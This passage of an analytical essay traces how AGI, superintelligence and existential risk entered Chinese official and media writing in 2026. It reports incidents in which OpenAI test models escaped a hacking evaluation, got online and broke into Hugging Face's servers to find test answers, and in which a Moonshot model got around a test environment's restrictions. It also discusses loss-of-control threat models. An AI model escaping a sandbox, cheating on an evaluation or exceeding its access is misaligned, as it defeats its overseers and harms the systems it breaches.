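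The plan gives the state a larger role in deciding who builds data centres and how customers find spare computing capacity. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium saw this as a campaign against waste. Officials want a national network that sends work to underused data centres, and they want more companies to rent computing from large cloud providers. By one measure, about 28 per cent of Chinese organizations' computing is in the cloud, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. These measures don't require the state to seize data centres from Alibaba or Tencent. The instruction to study very large clusters is closer to what a sprint would need. Chan's indicator would change if Beijing built such a cluster and reserved it for a single laboratory.

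The third indicator has become harder to interpret. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

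The draft could give officials a way to keep a powerful new model in China, which is the kind of change Chan said to watch for. But its special treatment of open-source technology suggests Beijing still wants Chinese models to spread abroad. The commerce ministry also said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. China might want such controls as leverage against American ones even if nobody in Beijing believed in AGI. How officials treat the next few major open releases will be better evidence than the draft.

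Openness is an imperfect test of whether a company is pursuing AGI, because companies have other reasons to publish or withhold their models. Sun describes DeepSeek's free models as a rational strategy for a company that is short of computing power and competes on efficiency. Chorzempa noted in March that the Five-Year Plan did not prevent companies such as Alibaba from keeping models closed. A laboratory could therefore publish its models while pursuing AGI, or stop publishing them only to earn more money.

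### Why company leaders talk about AGI

Chinese company leaders are much less cautious than the plans. Chan quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI", using the English abbreviation. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, said the company's original goal was to find out what AGI ultimately is. Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot because he saw AGI as a moonshot.

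In a speech in the autumn of 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and said the industry now considered it a certainty. He said AI would then progress to superintelligence that could repeatedly improve itself, which is close to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Wu thus kept most of the Western concept's original meaning, but unlike Good, he presented it as a company's road map.

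Johnson cites Wu's speech as a sign that the Party-state sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary. But Wu speaks for a company that sells cloud computing, and the promise of superintelligence gives customers and investors a reason to spend. Ambitious engineers may also prefer to work for someone who promises AGI. The founders can have these commercial motives and still be sincere, and several of them probably would pursue AGI without encouragement from investors.

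Ministries have to show results in employment, output and public services by a fixed date, and a minister who promised AGI by 2030 could easily fail. Companies can take that risk with their own money. In Sun's account, the state uses subsidies and contracts to make its priorities profitable, rather than telling firms which models to build. Zhipu, for example, adapted its models to Chinese chips because this had become almost a requirement for large public contracts. The same company can therefore pursue AGI and help officials meet their adoption targets, often with the same model.

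China's leaders know about these ambitions and evidently tolerate them. Xi met Liang in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang invited Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, to a meeting in early 2026. MiniMax also aims for AGI, through models that combine text with images and sound.

Companies may also gain more influence over policy. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, pointed out in the DigiChina forum that the Five-Year Plan promises companies a larger part in national decisions on technology. It also promises leading firms more freedom to choose technical routes in state-funded projects. If the people running those firms believe in AGI, they could start directing public money towards it without the Politburo deciding to join a race.

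### What domestic motives explain

Slower growth gives Beijing a strong reason to spread AI. Output reached 140.19 trillion yuan in 2025, according to the annual report of the NDRC, China's planning agency, *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026). The economy grew by about 5 per cent that year, roughly half its rate in 2010. The leadership's goal of doubling output per person between 2020 and 2035 requires average growth of about 4.7 per cent a year. The Five-Year Plan acknowledges that demand is too weak. Trivium China reports that the consumer subsidies for 2026 include AI devices.

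This motive is enough to explain the adoption targets, whether or not the planners believe in AGI. Their forecast suggests that they did not expect an intelligence explosion. In March 2026 the head of the planning agency cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The State Council had set the same figure for related industries in 2017. The two categories may differ, but the figure had not risen in nine years, even after ChatGPT arrived. Slower growth does not explain why the state funds research on brain-inspired machines that may produce nothing useful for decades.

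China's workforce is also ageing. At the end of 2024, about 310 million people, or 22 per cent of the population, were 60 or older. The AI+ plan promotes agents for dangerous jobs and jobs that employers struggle to fill, and AI for elderly care. Ageing is a good reason to develop robots, but it does not explain the rush to meet a target by 2027. For the next few years, the leadership seems more worried about a shortage of jobs than of workers. The CCP Central Committee's *Drawing Up the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development* describes employment and incomes as under considerable pressure, and the final plan aims to keep urban unemployment below 5.5 per cent. Officials who expected AGI to replace most workers by 2030 would probably not have thought the unemployment target realistic.

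Industrial upgrading explains more of the two plans' contents than any other motive. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a report from a research institute under the industry ministry, describes AI as moving from being capable to being useful. Murphy notes that universities and state institutes make a large share of China's scientific breakthroughs, which companies then struggle to turn into products. The Five-Year Plan uses the language of a race when it calls on China to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) in the use of AI in industry. It also calls for research spending to grow by at least 7 per cent a year, which would make it about 40 per cent higher after five years. Industrial upgrading does not explain the interest in AGI, however, because a steelworks can reduce defects without a machine that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

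Self-reliance explains the preference for Chinese chips, which American export controls have made more urgent. The Five-Year Plan's "extraordinary measures" also cover machine tools, scientific instruments and biomanufacturing, which China would want to make at home whatever happened in AI. The measures show some foreign influence, but it comes from Western industrial policy. Trivium China quotes an article in the Central Party School's journal that defended them by pointing to the American and European laws that subsidize chipmaking. Self-reliance can guide officials' choice of chip suppliers, but not how to divide the resulting computing power between frontier research and users such as hospitals or factories.

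Social control is harder to measure, and the plans give no figures for it. The State Council wants AI to help with public security, early warning of threats and the precise identification of information online. The Five-Year Plan directs government offices to introduce large models in a safe and orderly way. The Party wants chatbots to avoid forbidden subjects, so it has reason to fear AI that nobody can control, whether or not its leaders know Bostrom's work. But this motive is in tension with Beijing's support for open models, since anyone who downloads one can try to remove its political restrictions.

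Local officials have their own incentives. In July 2026 the government of Chongqing, a municipality of more than 30 million people, published its *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). The plan repeats the national target of 90 per cent adoption by 2030 and adds a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the city's "intelligent economy". Schaefer describes local governments that raced to build data centres to meet such targets, often without checking whether there was demand for them or enough grid power. The same rush to follow the central government's lead probably helped the term 通用人工智能 spread through provincial contests and subsidy programmes after the Politburo used it in 2023. Local incentives cannot explain why the Politburo used the term, or why a national plan used it again three years later.

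None of these motives required the drafters to mention 通用人工智能 (AGI) in the Five-Year Plan, since they could have kept every target and subsidy without it. The most likely source of the term is the Chinese scientists and company leaders who had argued for AGI for years, several of whom had picked up the idea while studying or working in the United States.

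## Superintelligence and human survival in official writing, 2026

Two months before China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is watching superintelligence"). In it, Peng Fei, one of the paper's commentators, interviewed Zeng Yi, the scientist who had led the drafting of the 2019 Beijing principles. China Daily followed in February with an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry".

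### Zeng Yi's appeal to slow down

Zeng distinguished AGI, a useful tool with roughly human-level ability, from superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect and resemble a living thing with its own consciousness. Zeng argued that even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could end in catastrophe, because its abilities would magnify the error. Developers now use human feedback to teach chatbots acceptable behaviour, but Zeng expected this method to fail with a superintelligence. Zeng concluded that it would be better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to rush society into irreversible danger.

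China Daily's editors mentioned an open letter calling for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence in their introduction to the piece, so they knew about the Western campaign. Zeng could have reached these views without the letter. The Beijing principles had warned of a "malicious AI race" in 2019, and Zeng had signed the American statement on extinction in 2023. His argument about mismatched goals is essentially Bostrom's, and his emphasis on consciousness resembles that of the 2021 paper Gao Wen co-wrote.

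In the Chinese text, 人民日报 (2026), Zeng said that "developed countries" (发达国家) with advanced technology had a special duty to prevent reckless development of superintelligence. China calls itself a developing country, so this wording places the duty on the United States and its allies. The English version in China Daily omits "developed", a politically important change that extends the duty to all countries with advanced AI, which would include China. It also omits Peng's complaint that some developed countries had pressed the accelerator to the floor.

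The Party's main newspaper published the interview, and one of its commentators conducted it, which shows that its editors considered an appeal to slow down acceptable. But the views were Zeng's. China Daily filed the English version under "From the Press" on its website, and the printed version carried a note that the views were not necessarily the paper's.

Other Party publications were sceptical of talk like Zeng's. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in June in *Qiushi*'s sister journal *Red Flag Manuscripts*, Yang Jianlei described AI as a tool of production without consciousness or values of its own, not a mysterious "digital life" or an all-powerful black box. Yang also warned that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement.

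### What Fudan's scholars meant by "existential"

That same month, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) that superintelligence was moving from imagination to reality. The report uses "ASI" for artificial superintelligence. Its Chinese edition, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), uses 超级智能, the term in the Chinese title of Bostrom's book.

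The Fudan scholars cited Western sources, including the International AI Safety Report led by Yoshua Bengio, Google DeepMind's scale of AI ability, and an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that had over 130,000 signatures by February. They took their central idea from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who describes people as living inside shared "spheres" that shelter them and shape their lives. A "spherical" risk, roughly, changes the whole sphere instead of damaging something inside it.

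Yang and colleagues at Fudan call this risk "existential", by which they mostly mean a change in how people exist as they come to live in symbiosis with intelligent systems. Bostrom uses the word for risks that could kill everybody or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The Fudan scholars proposed "intelligent contracts" between people and machines, in which software would monitor for ethical conflicts, suspend them when they arose, and leave the decision to people.

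Fudan scholars prepared the report for a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Xi spoke in July. It is academic work with no official force, but one of its expert advisers came from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, so at least one person involved in writing technical standards had probably seen its ideas.

### Xi on human control

Xi gave the keynote speech at the conference's opening on 17 July. According to The Straits Times, he said the authorities should pay close attention to AI's "intrinsic and derivative" risks, and AI should "always remain under human control". His remarks carry more weight than anything else published on the subject in China that year, because officials must follow them.

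The wording had precedents. China's 2021 ethical norms required that AI always remain under human control. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites that agreement and quotes another Chinese statement about preventing "risks beyond human control". MIRI, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, had an incentive to collect encouraging quotations, but the precedents are real. Xi's drafters could easily have taken the phrase from the government's own documents.

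Xi's sentence applies equally to a drone, a chatbot and a superintelligence, so it is better evidence that he wanted people to stay in charge of AI than that he expected a machine to try to take over. He also asked how people should get along with machines once they begin to think, which is closer to Zeng's subject, but he made no prediction. At the end of July, *People's Daily* interviewed Xue Lan about AI's challenge to human agency, and the newsletter Pekingnology translated the interview. Since it came so soon after the speech, the interview may show only that the newspaper was following Xi's lead.

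Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary published on *Qiushi*'s website on 24 July, made the link to Western warnings explicit. Zhong began by saying that something people had long feared had finally happened. In mid-July, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken out of a test of their hacking skills. The researchers had loosened the models' safety limits but blocked their direct internet access. The models found a security flaw, got online, inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

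Zhong used Bostrom's thought experiment to explain why a machine without malice would do this. In it, an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up the Earth to make them. Zhong also cited Geoffrey Hinton, who had put the chance of AI escaping control entirely at 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk, who feared that AGI might threaten human survival. Against them, Zhong quoted Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that loss of control was increasingly regarded as a real risk, but insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer. The commentary blamed the incident on America's market-first approach.

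### The September warnings

On 8 September, the American news site Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could get out of control and destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later, *Global Times* covered the story for Chinese readers, and the website of *Guangming Daily*, another Party newspaper, republished the *Global Times* report. Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) translates that report, which was fairly neutral and kept the qualification that the researchers did not see an imminent high-level threat.

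The same day, 观察者网 (Guancha) ran *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm"), a long and dramatic account of an essay by Jakub Pachocki. The site told readers that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it, and that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such systems. Chinese readers could therefore learn about the warnings from well-known domestic outlets within days.

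Chinese media were less welcoming when the Americans proposed a remedy. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, *Global Times*, which had reported the warning, attacked his appeal as a "Cold War" tactic. The difference is understandable, because a news report about frightened Americans does China no harm, whereas a slowdown might leave Chinese companies permanently behind. Amodei was also an easy target because he had campaigned for tighter limits on China's access to chips. But *Global Times* has little authority, and in January the more authoritative *People's Daily* had printed Zeng's advice to slow down.

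Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was the most senior official to write about AI's dangers that week. In an essay published on 13 September, he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as American models that could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that Chen did not mention human extinction. His main worry was that deepfakes and influence operations could destroy social stability, and his second was cyberattacks that steal personal and sensitive data.

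According to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026), Chen warned that a fake video of Xi or another leader could spread instantly and cause unrest, and wanted the Party to tighten its control of AI. Chen also expected countries whose algorithms found targets faster to gain a tactical advantage in war. PLA writers had made similar claims about speed since AlphaGo, and this advantage does not require AGI.

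Chen was worried about people turning AI against the Party rather than about AI itself, which Anthropic's researchers feared. This difference may not mean that Chen was replying to them and substituting the Party's survival for humanity's. The essay came out only five days after the Axios story, and a minister's essay may take longer than that to write and approve. A security minister would probably have written about deepfakes and hacking anyway. The essay is better evidence of what Chen's ministry considered urgent when extinction was in the news than of how it judged the Anthropic warnings.

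### Trump's "super intelligence"

Later that month the vocabulary became a diplomatic issue. Xi and President Donald Trump had agreed in May to restart official talks on AI, and they met again in the United States in September. At a briefing on 25 September, American officials consistently said "super intelligence" where they would previously have said "AI".

The Chinese foreign ministry replied politely the next day. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson took the American position seriously and said that China "respects the U.S. formulation". The spokesperson also said that AI was still developing and that all sides could use the latest developments to deepen their discussions and seek consensus. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026)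 quoted the word "respects" in its headline.

This is weak evidence that Beijing had begun to accept the idea of superintelligence. The two presidents had just met, and ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the governments agreed on a formal mechanism for AI talks on the day of the statement, with a session to follow in November. An argument over a name would have been a poor start to the talks, and China gave up nothing by respecting the American choice. The spokesperson also kept using "artificial intelligence" for the technology itself.

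On 29 September, Trump signed an order that told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to write a legal definition. If China had adopted the new name, it would still not have adopted Bostrom's concept, because the American term covered the AI that already existed, including systems far less capable than people at many things.

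Chinese commentators were freer than the foreign ministry to criticise the change. Jiang Yuhao argued in the journal *Cultural Aspect* that a new term would not solve AI's economic problems, because productivity gains had stayed mostly within the technology sector. Mei Yang took the name as a sign of strategic intent. The title of Mei's October article, *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* (2026) ("From 'AI' to 'super intelligence'"), continues with the claim that the United States is turning AI into a project of national strategic competition.

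Mei also translated Trump's term as 超级智能, the word on the cover of Bostrom's book. Chinese texts written after September 2026 may therefore use 超级智能 to mean either a machine far more capable than people or what the US government currently means by AI. Anyone counting uses of the word will have to separate the two meanings.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (青原), probably a pen name. Most of the essay concerns international cooperation, but one sentence is unusual for such a journal.

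Qing Yuan raises the risk to human survival at the end of a paragraph on dangers that cross borders, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Even more alarming, Qing Yuan writes, frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints (脱离人类约束的迹象). Qing Yuan adds that during an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that major risks threatening human survival (威胁人类生存) might even emerge.

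The usual Chinese translation of "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸. Yu Huashen used it in an August column, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026), which summarized Aschenbrenner's essay and research from Bostrom's former institute at Oxford. Yu described automated researchers who might fit ten years of progress into one. 爆炸 is the word for a bomb exploding. Qing Yuan's 爆发 is broader, and people also use it for volcanic eruptions, epidemics and sudden growth. jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 as the looser "intelligence burst", which could mean that AI gets much better very quickly.

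"Intelligence explosion" is still the better translation here, because a burst of new products would not by itself give a machine unexpected goals. Earlier in the essay, Qing Yuan described advanced agents as already showing signs of continuous self-evolution (持续自我进化), with abilities that ordinary tests could not predict. The two passages together cover most of what Good and Bostrom feared, although Qing Yuan did not explain how one machine would design a better one. The idea was also familiar in Chinese industry by then. The AI company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea".

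Qing Yuan named no Western source for any of this. The essay cites the World Bank only for figures showing that a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. The main authority it quotes is Xi's July speech. Its call to keep AI under human control closely follows Xi's wording, but the quotations from Xi contain nothing about an intelligence explosion or human survival.

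Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judged this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Comparison with other statements supports his judgement. Andrew Yao had said in 2024 that people might be "eliminated", and an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website had mentioned human survival in 2025, but both statements came from individuals in less important venues. Xi has more authority than *Qiushi*, but his public language was milder. The safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025 described machines competing with people for control, but did not say that humanity might die out.

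The main reply to Sheehan is that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Nobody outside the Party can rule this out, but the essay's warning about human survival was probably not a slip. On 27 November the journal's website reissued the essay in three parts and repeated the warning word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). If senior officials had objected to the warning, the editors would probably not have printed it again eleven days later. This suggests that senior officials at least tolerated it, but not that the Politburo had discussed the matter.

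Qing Yuan also did not call for slower development. The website reissued the remedies as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Jointly build a just and reasonable system of global AI governance"). They include red lines, early warning and emergency response, but also room for industry to experiment. Since rival blocs distrust each other, Qing Yuan proposed that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. This suggests that Qing Yuan did not think an intelligence explosion was close, since someone who did would probably have started with the laboratories that might cause it.

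Qing Yuan's essay adopts the Western warning about loss of control, by the standard used for the safety frameworks, but not the race idea. Its section on weak governance, reissued as *全球人工智能治理体系存在哪些短板* (2026) ("What are the weaknesses of the global AI governance system?"), criticises unnamed countries for repeated export controls and exclusive clubs.

### Incidents, diplomacy or Western texts

Bostrom's book had been available in Chinese for more than eleven years when *Qiushi* published the essay, so the book alone cannot explain why such a warning appeared there in November 2026. AI's behaviour had changed more recently. The attack on Hugging Face came in July, and in August researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the restrictions of a test environment, so the problem was no longer confined to American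 laboratories.

These incidents probably explain Qing Yuan's claim that models already show signs of escaping constraints. They cannot explain the rest of the sentence, because neither model had undergone an intelligence explosion or threatened human survival. A writer needs a theory about goals and growing power to get from a model that cheats on a test to a machine that endangers everyone. The theory available in China came largely from Bostrom and other Western writers, often through Chinese scientists.

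Zhong Yan's July commentary combines the two. OpenAI's models prompted it, and it uses Bostrom's paper clip example as its explanation. Its listed editors, Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming, are also credited with planning the November reissue of Qing Yuan's essay, so at least some of the staff who promoted the essay had handled an article that discussed Bostrom by name. This is an unusually close link between the Western argument and the official text, though it does not prove that Qing Yuan had read the commentary.

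In an interview for Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, Sheehan said that Americans fit every incident and breakthrough into a story about whether AGI is near, whereas China's leaders judge new evidence without that conclusion in mind. If so, events may have mattered more to those leaders than books, and an actual escape would impress them more than another essay predicting one. Zhong is a partial exception because Zhong fit the July incident into the Western story, but in a website commentary rather than in advice to the Politburo.

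Diplomacy may explain the timing of the essay, which *Qiushi* published three days before Xi and Trump met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Warning of a danger that no country can handle alone supports China's case for joint rules and against export controls, whether or not the writer expects it to arise. After the meeting, Trump said the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short published account added little detail. Both commitments, as the Americans described them, could apply to the AI of 2026, so the leaders could agree to them without sharing a view of superintelligence.

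The incidents probably did the most to make the warning credible in China, while Western writers supplied its most alarming part and the summit gave *Qiushi* a reason to print it that week. These influences are impossible to measure separately, partly because the incidents also changed what Westerners wrote. The New York Times article that Cowhig quotes reports that some American AI leaders had long feared a catastrophe but grew more worried after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The extinction warnings that Chinese newspapers relayed in September were therefore partly a reaction to an event Zhong had described on *Qiushi*'s website in July.
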